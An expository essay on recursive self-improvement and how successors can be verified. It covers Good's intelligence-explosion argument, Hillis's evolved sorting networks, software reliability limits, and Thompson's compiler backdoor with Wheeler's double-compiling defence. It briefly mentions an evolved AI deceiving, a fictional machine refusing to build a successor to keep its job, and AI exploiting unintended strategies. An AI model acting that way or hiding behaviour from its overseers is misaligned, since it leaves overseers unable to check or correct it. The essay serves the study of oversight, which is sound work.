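# Machines that build better machines, and whether their successors can be verified and trusted

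## The argument for machines that build better machines

In recursive self-improvement, a system helps make a better version of itself, or a better successor, which is then better at making the next one. The system might be a program that rewrites its own code, an AI model that helps train its replacement, or a machine that assembles another machine. People have discussed the idea since the first electronic computers, but for a long time it was only speculation. It is now also a practical matter, because AI companies use their own models for part of their research.

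Anyone who uses the last machine in such a chain relies on something that no person designed and perhaps no person understands. The machine that built it may also have had faults.

### The early arguments

Early computer scientists often thought a self-improving program would be an easier route to artificial intelligence than writing an intelligent program directly. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces this hope to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it, because an adult mind would be too hard to program.

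Five years later McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten people to study the whole subject. They gave three sentences to self-improvement, the fifth of their seven topics. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement", and said that some schemes for this already existed and that the question seemed open to abstract study. They also wrote that the main obstacle to simulating the brain's higher functions was not the capacity of the machines but "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If human programming is the main obstacle, a machine that can program would help more than a faster machine. The statistician Irving John Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating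 Instruments and Machines*, had already put the threshold between machines inferior and superior to man at about the point where the machine "could do its own programming".

The mathematician John von Neumann worried about a more basic question, whether a machine can build anything more complicated than itself. Living things reproduce without becoming less complicated, and over long stretches of evolution they have become more so. Yet there is a decent argument that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that assembles another must contain a full description of it plus rules for putting it together, so complication ought to fall at every step.

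In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann answered the puzzle with a design for a machine that floats among a large supply of simple parts. Unit A builds whatever a coded description specifies, and unit B copies descriptions. A controller, C, runs A to build the new machine, runs B to copy the description, places the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If A + B + C is given a description of itself, it produces a working duplicate that contains a copy of the description. If the description also specifies another device, F, it produces F as well. A chance change to the F part of the description then passes to the descendants without stopping them from reproducing.

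Von Neumann concluded, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that there is a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, construction can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate and no proper definition of complication.

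The design removes an objection, but it doesn't by itself produce better machines. Unit A only follows a description, and a more complicated product needs a longer description. Chance mutation is one source of longer descriptions. Whether a machine can deliberately invent a more capable machine is a separate question, which Yampolskiy still called the fundamental open problem of the field in 2015.

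*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

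Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, published a similar argument in 1966, which Yampolskiy also quotes. He wrote that once people have written programs that can really improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and the machine will improve both itself and its picture of itself. Minsky found it hard to say how close this threshold was, but Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

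### Good's argument in steps

Good's version takes only a few lines, and some of the steps are implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled them in. Laid out in full, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any that humans can design.
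4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to each one after it.
7. So if every machine does what it is capable of, there will be a series of ever more intelligent machines.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Humans can design the first ultraintelligent machine, so anything better than every machine humans can design is also better than that first one.

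The argument rests on several assumptions that can be disputed. One is that intelligence exists and that amounts of it can be compared between very different systems, which Chalmers grants for the sake of argument. Another is that someone will build the first such machine. Good reported an objection to this from the scientist B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost, though he gave no real support for that figure.

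The "if" in step 7 also matters, because a war could interrupt the series, people could forbid it, or the machines could decline to continue. Chalmers calls these defeaters. Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, but he pointed out that the machine could still improve itself gradually.

Step 6 looks weakest. It assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design the next machine, which might not be true. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than its maker, as the argument requires, but the series levels off about 21% above where it began. So even if the conclusion in step 7 is true, an explosion isn't guaranteed.

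Even if every step holds, "better" in this argument means better at intellectual work, including design. None of the seven steps covers what the machines are trying to do, or whether anyone could find that out by examining them. If "better" in step 3 were changed to "better and safe", the step would no longer follow, because skill at designing machines doesn't by itself determine what kind of machine the designer will produce.

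In a lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In his 1965 paper, he wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yampolskiy both quote this sentence, the paper's most famous, but stop just before the condition.

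This condition is odd because the advice on how to control the machine is to come from the machine itself, so anyone who follows it must already have some reason to trust the machine. The difficulty grows with each generation of machines. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### What counts as recursive

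Plenty of software changes itself without getting better at improving itself. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to avoid detection. A spam filter improves with every message users mark as junk, but its way of learning stays the same. Yampolskiy reserves the word "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better". Engineering a faster kind of memory counts by that standard, but buying more memory doesn't.

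Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, make the distinction exact. They divide a learning system into a policy *h*, which governs how it carries out tasks; an inductive bias *B*, which covers everything that settles how it learns, such as the choice of training data and objective; and an update function *U*, the procedure that revises *B*. One cycle of improvement then looks like this, with a prime marking each part as it stands at the end of the cycle:

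$$h' = \mathcal{A}_{B}(h, E)$$

$$(B', U') = U(B, h', F)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, *E* is new experience, and *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. Ordinary machine learning has only the top line. People choose *B*, and it stays fixed. Some methods choose *B* automatically, but they use a fixed procedure. In recursive self-improvement, *U* appears on both sides of the lower line, so the procedure for making improvements also improves itself.

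Their example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software, that often submits repairs it hasn't tested. It might add a line to its own instructions telling it to run the tests, which changes *h*. It might change the rule that selects its training examples so that it trains on more cases of missed tests, which changes *B*. Or it might replace its method for revising such rules, for example by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting one, and use the new method from then on. Only this last change is recursive in their sense.

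AI that assists human developers is a less clear case, because programmers have always used better software to write better software. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive improvement, as opposed to the direct kind, in which the system makes all the changes itself. A useful test is to imagine that the developers had to build the next model with last year's assistant. If the result would be much the same, the assistant is a convenience. If it would be clearly worse, or years late, then improvements in the assistant are contributing to improvements in the next model. One can try to measure how much they contribute at today's AI laboratories.

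### Three questions about a successor

Suppose a company uses a small program that takes a year and reports whether it is a leap year, and a machine writes a replacement that runs twice as fast. Before switching over, the company would want to know whether the new program is really better, whether it still does everything the old one had to do, and whether anyone at the company is in a position to tell. The same questions apply to an AI system that proposes its own successor:

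- Is the successor better?
- Does it keep the required constraints?
- Can an overseer tell?

Pu and colleagues organize their survey around nearly the same division, under the names improvement validity, constraint preservation and effective oversight. The three questions are separate because their answers can differ. A replacement can be faster but wrong, or faster and right without anyone being able to establish that it's right, in which case the company is relying on luck. The answers also don't carry over from one generation to the next. If a system can revise how it scores its successors, a higher score may only reflect a change in what it measures.

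An overseer can check the leap-year program very well because it has a complete specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose the replacement is faster because it omits the exception for century years.

Testing means observing the program on a sample of cases. Someone who tries every year from 1901 to 2099 will find no mistake, because 2000 is a leap year under either rule, but the program will fail in 2100. Verification means establishing that the program meets its specification in every case covered. If the program accepts the years 1 to 9999, a computer can run all of them and compare the answers with the rule, which will reveal the fault.

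Testing a program on every possible input soon becomes impossible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion billion pairs a second would need about ten trillion years to check them all. Verification then requires a mathematical proof that covers all cases at once.

Trusting something means relying on it beyond what anyone has checked directly. The company that tests the program up to 2099 and then uses it for 2100 is trusting it, in this case mistakenly. Trust can still be reasonable, and nobody could get through a day without it, but it needs evidence. A tester who deliberately included some century years would have had much better grounds for trust, and so would one who knew something reassuring about how the program came to exist. The computer designer Danny Hillis has claimed that even programs that evolved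 inside a computer, with no human author, deserve trust.

### When checking is easier than making

One reason for hope is that judging a piece of work often takes far less effort or skill than producing it. A sudoku with 30 numbers filled in has 51 blank squares, and there are about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> ways to write digits into them. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that the original numbers are still in place and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once. A patient child can do this without knowing how the solver worked or whether the solver was honest. McCarthy and colleagues had this kind of task in mind in 1955 when they called a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can distinguish a valid answer from an invalid one.

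If judging a successor were like this, people could stay in charge of machines much cleverer than themselves. They would write down what they wanted, let the machines search, and reject anything that failed the check.

But the check can only catch violations of the requirements on the list. A child who has never heard of the rule about boxes will accept grids that break it, and a solver that looks for the quickest way to pass the child's check may produce such grids. The leap-year program can also mislead a user, even with a valid proof that it follows the modern rule, if the requirements don't state which calendar the user means. England still used the older Julian calendar in 1700, so it had a 29 February that year, which the program would tell a historian did not exist.

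The omissions are much harder to find for an AI system with broad abilities. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that the usual way of building AI, around a fixed objective, will become untenable in real-world use because of "the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly." Good's aim of "serving human beings" is an example, since it has no list of rows and columns to check. An overseer would have to work out what the successor would do in situations that haven't come up yet and then decide whether that counts as service, which may be no easier than designing the successor.

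Von Neumann suspected that some abilities might have no specification of manageable length. People can describe how to recognize a triangle, but the description grows as it covers triangles with curved or broken sides. He thought the simplest complete description of the general ability to see that one shape resembles another might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If he was right, an overseer checking a machine with such an ability would have no specification simpler than the machine to check it against.

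He also considered having a second machine check the first. The second machine's errors then go unchecked, and however many machines are added, the last one has nothing to check it. His remedy for random breakdowns was to run three machines side by side and take the majority result after every operation. If each machine errs once in 10<sup>10</sup> operations, a single machine will make about 100 errors in a calculation of 10<sup>12</sup> operations. With three machines, the chance that two err on the same operation is about 3 in 10<sup>20</sup>, or roughly 3 in 100 million over the whole calculation. These figures assume that the machines fail independently. Three copies of the faulty leap-year program would all give the same wrong answer for 2100, so a majority vote would not catch the error.

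## Hillis's evolved programs and trust through testing

Danny Hillis wanted to build a thinking machine, and in 1983 he co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation to make the kind of computer he thought it would need. The company's Connection Machine had 65,536 simple processors working at the same time. By the early 1990s Hillis had come to doubt that people could design an intelligence to run on such a machine, and he proposed having the computer evolve one instead. He argued that people could rely on evolved programs without understanding them if the programs had passed hard enough tests.

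### The argument for evolving a mind

Hillis, in *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter of a 1995 book about scientists and their ideas, began with the way engineers cope with complicated machines. His argument runs like this:

1. Engineers divide a complicated machine into modules. Teams agree on how the modules will connect, and each team then designs its own, dividing it again if necessary.
2. This works only if the modules affect each other mainly through the agreed connections.
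3. The brain probably doesn't divide so neatly. Living things have a rough hierarchy of parts, but many interactions cut across it.
4. So ordinary engineering is unlikely to produce a mind in a reasonable time.
5. Evolution did produce minds, without any engineering.
6. Computers are now fast enough to simulate evolution. A person can therefore state what a program should accomplish and let the computer evolve a program that accomplishes it.

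Hillis thought tens of thousands of people could in principle build a mind in parts, with one group building a vision box, another a grammar box, and so on down to a box that judges depth from focus. He guessed that this would take them three hundred years, and he wanted to finish in his lifetime. In Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), he said that engineering and evolution are the only known ways to make extremely complicated things, and that evolution will make the more complex ones.

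Step 4 doesn't quite follow from step 3. Even if the human brain is a tangle, some other kind of mind might divide into modules. Hillis later had second thoughts about step 3. In Web of Stories' *Nature*, part of an interview recorded in 2016, he said that nature works much more like an engineer, with modules that can improve internally while the connections between them change slowly. Otherwise, he thought, a couple of billion years would not have been enough to try out the necessary combinations of genes. This makes evolution and engineering less different, though an engineer still couldn't learn from it what the modules of a mind are.

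In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) was wary of the hope that a large enough network of randomly connected artificial neurons would simply begin to think. He called it "a seductive idea" because it promised intelligence without the trouble of understanding it, but complained that it gave no guidance on how to build the network and no insight into why it would work. Simulated evolution resolves the first complaint because it is a definite procedure that a computer can run. It still does not explain why the resulting programs work, and Hillis relied on testing to make up for that.

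A similar argument appeared in machine learning a generation later. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, listed dozens of techniques that might be building blocks of intelligence and pointed out that even after finding them all, someone would still have to combine them, and a block that works well with some may work badly with others. The notable attempts he knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks, whereas a general intelligence might need hundreds.

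Clune instead proposed an AI-generating algorithm, a search that learns as much of the design as possible. It would find the neural network's structure, its learning procedure, and the environments in which it learns. In Pu and colleagues' terms, these all belong to *B*, which determines how a system learns, while people still choose the search that revises *B*. The scheme therefore becomes recursive in their sense only if the search also improves itself.

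Clune drew part of his evidence from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program it by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let programs learn the whole task, with better results. Like Hillis, he also cited human evolution to show that a simple process can produce general intelligence. But he objected to calling his proposal an evolutionary approach, because the search could use other methods of optimization. In both his proposal and Hillis's plan, people set the conditions and the search finds the design.

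Clune was much more worried about the product. He conceded that its makers would have less control than if they had built it piece by piece, that its values would be less likely to match theirs, and that it would probably be a very large black box. If the makers copied natural competition, they might get an AI that deceives because deception helped its ancestors survive. He added that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that the difference might not matter. Hillis, by contrast, treated an evolved program's ancestry as a reason to trust it.

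### The sorting experiment

The best-documented support for Hillis's view is an experiment with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. Four numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. These comparisons turn the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into 2, 4, 3, 1; then 2, 4, 1, 3; then 1, 4, 2, 3; then 1, 3, 2, 4; and finally 1, 2, 3, 4.

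The aim is to sort with as few comparisons as possible. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) chose networks that sort 16 numbers because human designers had worked on that case for years and had repeatedly been wrong about what was possible. Bose and Nelson conjectured in 1962 that 65 comparisons was the minimum, but by 1969 the record was 60.

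| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolved without parasites | 65 |
| Hillis, evolved with parasites | 61 |

Hillis ran populations of 65,536 candidate networks, arranged on a grid, for up to 5,000 generations. Each candidate had two sets of instructions, much as an animal has two copies of most genes, and each set specified 60 comparisons. Where the sets agreed, the network made one comparison, and where they differed it made both, so a network could have from 60 to 120 comparisons.

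In every generation, the computer ran each network on a random sample of inputs and scored it by the share it sorted correctly. It discarded the worse half of the population, paired nearby survivors, mixed their instructions and added a few random mutations. The offspring then took their parents' places on the grid.

This produced a network with 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. One good solution, or a few equally good ones, would spread across the grid, and after that the population usually stopped improving, because any small change made a network worse before further changes could make it better. The tests had also become too easy. Almost all surviving networks passed most of them, so the scores no longer distinguished good networks from slightly better ones.

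Hillis's remedy was to let the tests evolve too. He added a second population, called parasites, each a group of 10 to 20 test inputs. A parasite's score was the number of its inputs that the network at the same grid position failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design spread, the inputs that exposed its faults therefore spread too, which stopped the design from taking over. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons, and each generation took less computing because a few well-chosen tests were enough.

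Harder tests don't always help, however. If the parasites defeat every network equally, all the networks get the same score and selection can't favor the better ones. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) describes a way to reduce this problem by making the parasites less harsh, and its results with sorting networks suggest that this can help.

The figures in the 1990 paper are a little less dramatic than the usual story. Hillis gave every starting network in this experiment the same 32 opening comparisons, because most of the best human designs began with them. *Out of Control*, however, has every program starting as a random sequence of instructions, and Hillis himself spoke of programs that evolved "from nothing". The 32 comparisons made up more than half of the final network, which was still one comparison longer than Green's. Later computer searches have done better at other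 sizes. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* reports improved networks for 18 to 23 inputs and for many larger sizes, but not for 16.

### Verifying a network that nobody understands

In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, another part of the 2016 Web of Stories interview, Hillis recalled that he could read every line of his evolved sorting programs but could not explain why they sorted numbers, though this doesn't matter for a sorting network.

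Sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, which is a lot of tests. But by a theorem called the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will correctly sort every list of any numbers. Each of the 16 positions can hold a zero or a one, so there are only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, lists to try. (It is a coincidence that this is also the size of Hillis's population.)

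Suppose a network fails on some list, so that a 9 comes out ahead of a 4. Replacing every number in the original list that is 9 or more with a one, and every smaller number with a zero, can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order. The network therefore moves the zeros and ones as it moved the original numbers, except where it compares two equal digits, and then a swap makes no difference. A one comes out ahead of a zero, so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones. A network that sorts all 65,536 binary lists correctly therefore sorts every list correctly.

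Running all of them through a 61-comparison network takes about four million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. This fully verifies the network, and the person running the test doesn't need to know anything about the network's design or ancestry.

The parasites alone could not have established this. If a network fails on one of the 65,536 binary lists, a random sample of 15 lists will miss the fault more than 99.9% of the time. Evolved tests should do better than random ones, but a network that passes them may still have a fault that no parasite has found. The complete check would find any such fault because it tests every list.

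Trusting an evolved sorting network through testing still depends on some human understanding. Nobody needs to understand the network itself, but the testing relies on a theorem that someone had to prove about all sorting networks. The networks are also very limited. They can only swap numbers, so they cannot lose or invent any, and a test only has to check whether the output is in order. A general-purpose program could pass the same test by returning an empty list.

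The check also doesn't show that a network is as short as possible. It is easy to tell whether a successor still does its job and is shorter than its predecessor, but showing that it is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter network, which is far harder. *Optimal size*, a page on mathematical work on the problem, puts the minimum for 16 inputs between 53 and 60 comparisons.

### From sorting to flying

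In *Out of Control*, Hillis proposed applying the method to software that flies airplanes. Programs would evolve to steer a plane while small parasitic programs tried to crash it. He said he would rather fly with software evolved this way than with software he had written himself. An evolved program would have faced "thousands of full-time adversaries", whereas engineers were finding it impossible to test very large programs thoroughly.

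Hillis expected people to find this frightening. But a human pilot, he argued, is also run by a program that nobody understands and that a very similar process produced, yet passengers have great confidence in pilots. He had much less confidence in the airplane, which a lot of clever people had designed very precisely. On a 747, Marvin Minsky once showed him a card advertising that the plane had hundreds of thousands of tiny parts, all working together, and asked whether that didn't make him feel confident.

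The comparison shows that people can reasonably trust something they can't explain. But passengers have better reasons to trust a pilot than the fact that humans evolved. Airlines have records of a great many flights by people with similar brains, examiners test each pilot individually, and the pilot also wants to survive the flight. A newly evolved program has no such record.

Hillis would have defended his sorting program by pointing to its ancestors, which he described as a line of hundreds of thousands of programs that did the job and whose lives depended on doing it. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a network in the experiment only had to score better than half of its rivals to survive, and the early survivors sorted badly. Each generation also brought new mutations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based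 Systems*, make a similar point about ordinary software repairs, which can introduce a fault worse than the one they remove.

They also calculate how much confidence a method's record justifies in its next product. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and a program that lands an airplane is very different from one that sorts numbers.

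The biologist Stuart Kauffman raised a more direct objection. According to *Out of Control*, when a student asked him after one of his lectures how you can be sure that evolution won't create things you don't want, he replied, "You can't."

Taken literally, this is too strong. Hillis didn't want his airplane to crash, and the parasites would select against crashing. The test can include any unwanted effect that somebody can recognize and score. Kauffman's reply holds for effects that nobody has thought to score. Suppose the evolved software never crashes the plane in the simulator, but keeps it steady by moving the control surfaces so often that they wear out in a month. Parasites whose score counts only crashes won't find that in any number of generations. An engineer could add wear to the score, and then passenger comfort, fuel and noise, but would have to think of each one first.

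Researchers who evolve programs do get surprises of this sort. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from people in the field, including cases in which evolution revealed hidden bugs in their code. Clune likewise called it routine for AI to find strategies that its makers never intended. Such surprises may be welcome in a sorting network, which anyone can check completely, but they are less welcome in an airplane.

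### How much testing a rare failure needs

Even if the score covers everything that matters, we still need to know how many tests would justify boarding the plane. Civil aviation commonly requires that a critical system cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

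If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours of testing is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a test so long that software at the limit, with λ = 10<sup>−9</sup>, would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

$$T \geq \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

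Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test.

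Littlewood and Strigini instead ask how likely software is to keep working after it passes a test. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance that it runs another *t* hours without failure, after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion.

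Removing faults as they appear, which is roughly what selection does, has the same problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs researchers had found in a real program and extended it to the ten-hour-flight target. By that estimate, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

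Parasites may well find faults much faster, because they search for inputs that cause failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. But when they stop finding faults, we can't calculate a failure rate from that, because the calculations above assume that test cases occur about as often as they would in real use, and the parasites' test cases don't. There may be no faults left, or the parasites may be bad at finding the rest. We can find out which by testing a sorting network on all 65,536 binary lists, but there is no such list of tests for flight software.

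Faster computers have cut the time needed for very long tests. If a simulator runs a thousand times faster than real time on 10,000 computers, it can complete three billion hours of flight in 300 hours, less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing makes very long tests feasible, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each result is correct. For example, if the simulator leaves out ice on the speed sensors, even three billion hours of testing won't show how the program handles it.

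Evolving several programs and taking a vote among their outputs would not help much either. In experiments with separately written programs, voting improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the others. Programs that evolved against the same parasites would probably fail on the same inputs even more often.

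These limits apply equally to hand-written software, so they don't show that Hillis should have preferred his own code. When he made his claim, the certification rules for airliner software required evidence of good development practice but set no numerical failure rate, because nobody knew how to demonstrate one. He may have been right that a program bred among thousands of adversaries would be safer than one he had written and tested in the usual way. But the added safety would come mostly from the adversaries, and an engineer can use the same adversaries to test hand-written code. Other engineers can also read that code, argue about it, and work out what went wrong after an accident.

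Hillis was right that people can rely completely on a program nobody understands if they have a full specification and a check that covers every case. They lack these for flight software and for today's coding agents, which developers select by benchmark score, so passing tests supports a more modest trust in those programs. Under British nuclear guidelines of the period, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. It is feasible to test software on about 30,000 realistic demands, and handling them all without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. A plant or an airplane could use an evolved controller that passed this test if a separate, much simpler safety system could take over when it failed. But Hillis wanted to evolve a mind, which has no specification like "put these numbers in order" and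 no obvious simple system that could take over from it.

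## Compilers that build their own next version

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read. A processor can run only machine code, a string of numbers that stand for very simple instructions. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, and the file it produces is called an executable.

A compiler is a program, so something has to compile it. Developers have to write the first compiler for a new language in some other language. They usually write later versions in the new language and compile each one with the version before it, for example using version 5 to compile the source code of version 6. Often they then compile version 6 again with itself, so that the compiler also benefits from its own improvements.

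Developers read the source code of each new version, but hardly anyone reads the executable. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, pointed out that when a compiler builds its next version, it can add behavior that appears nowhere in the source code. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

By that standard almost nobody could trust a computer. There are now two good remedies, one using a second compiler and the other a mathematical proof.

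### Compiling twice

The first remedy is diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer suggested in a very short online posting in 1998. Wheeler (2009) worked out the details in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that the method works and tried it on real compilers.

Suppose someone has an executable of tcc, a small compiler for the language C, along with the source code it supposedly came from. They want to know whether the two match. They also have GCC, a much larger C compiler by other developers, which they have some reason to trust. The procedure is:

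1. Compile the tcc source code with the tcc executable. The result should be identical to that executable. This step is only a control, which shows that the build is repeatable. A corrupted compiler can pass it too.
2. Compile the tcc source code with GCC, which gives a second tcc.
3. Compile the tcc source code again, this time with the second tcc, which gives a third.
4. Compare the third tcc with the original executable, bit for bit.

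If *s* is the source code, *A* the original executable, *G* the GCC compiler and *c*(*s*, *X*) the result of compiling *s* with compiler *X*, the test is whether

$$c(s,\, c(s, G)) = A$$

The second tcc will not match the original, because GCC and tcc choose different machine instructions for the same source code. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will almost certainly turn it into different files, but both files will print 4. Likewise, the original tcc and the second tcc are different files, but they should write the same executable when given the same source code. If the original contains something that isn't in the source code, the second tcc won't have it, because GCC built it from the source code alone. The third tcc will then differ from the original.

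The method also works if the predecessor had different source code, as it usually does in a chain of versions. In that case, GCC compiles the source code of version 5, and the resulting compiler compiles the source code of version 6.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler stated the argument in formal logic, used one program to find the proofs and another to check every step. The main theorem says that if the two files match, the executable does exactly what its source code specifies, and nothing else. It needs these assumptions:

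- The trusted compiler translates the predecessor's source code correctly.
- The predecessor's source code, once correctly translated, is a compiler that can translate the successor's source code correctly.
- The tester performed both compilations as described, on computers that didn't interfere, and compared the right files with a reliable comparison program.

The first assumption holds even if GCC has many bugs or contains malicious code, as long as neither affects how it translates this one program.

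According to a second theorem, the files will match if nobody has tampered with anything, the predecessor is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), and the executable really came from the stated source code by the stated process. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, two of them for the language Lisp:

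| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc | GCC | Match, after two repairs to tcc |
| Small Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Match |
| Corrupted version of the same Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Mismatch |
| GCC's C compiler | Intel's C compiler | Match, after changes to the build |

The corrupted Lisp compiler translated an ordinary sample program correctly and could reproduce itself, so neither test revealed the corruption. Double-compiling revealed it, and a listing of the differences led Wheeler directly to the extra code.

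The other mismatches had innocent causes. A bug in tcc made it write some instructions in a six-byte form when three bytes would have been enough, but only when tcc had compiled itself. Tcc also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes without setting the last two, so whatever was in memory ended up in the file. According to GCC's documentation, the compiler rebuilt itself completely at each stage, but the build process copied one library from the previous stage, so the final executable mixed the output of two compilers. Wheeler took a long time to track this down.

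These tests show that the method works on a compiler as large as GCC and can catch a corrupted compiler, but not that the compilers people were using in 2009 were clean. Wheeler first wanted to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, but the Fedora project had not recorded enough information to recreate it. He built a new copy for the experiment instead. In the tcc test, GCC was hardly an independent check because it had also compiled the first tcc in the chain.

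### Reproducible builds and independent checkers

Missing records like Fedora's are a common problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. Reproducible builds can expose someone who alters an executable after its developers have built it, or who gives one developer a bad set of tools. In 2015, for example, a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps without changing their source code. Anyone who rebuilt one of those apps reproducibly with the genuine tools would have got a different file.

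But if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file. Double-compiling needs reproducible builds and adds a compiler with a different history.

A match is stronger evidence when the two compilers' histories differ more. As with von Neumann's three machines, agreement means little if the flaws are shared. Two compilers with a common ancestor may both have inherited its flaws, and so may its other descendants, so trying more of them doesn't help.

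Wheeler thinks the objection that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs mostly doesn't apply here. In the best-known experiment on such programs, they had to agree on a million inputs, while double-compiling uses only one pair, the source code of the predecessor and of the successor. Two teams might easily make the same mistake with a difficult input, but they are very unlikely to write the same hidden, self-preserving change by accident. The method is therefore much better at exposing deliberate tampering than ordinary bugs that both compilers share.

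The tester can also choose the second compiler after any tampering has happened. It might be decades old, run on a different kind of processor, or be a slow, simple one that the tester wrote for this test and never released.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a real application of the technique to GNU Mes, a small compiler that developers use as a starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system from source code. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got identical files. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because the three systems shared so many components.

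Even when double-compiling with a completely unrelated compiler produces a match, someone still has to review the source code, though they can read it instead of the machine code. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to their programs that collected usage data. Wheeler says that double-compiling typically couldn't detect this. If a compiler's source code includes instructions to add such calls, its executable still matches its source code.

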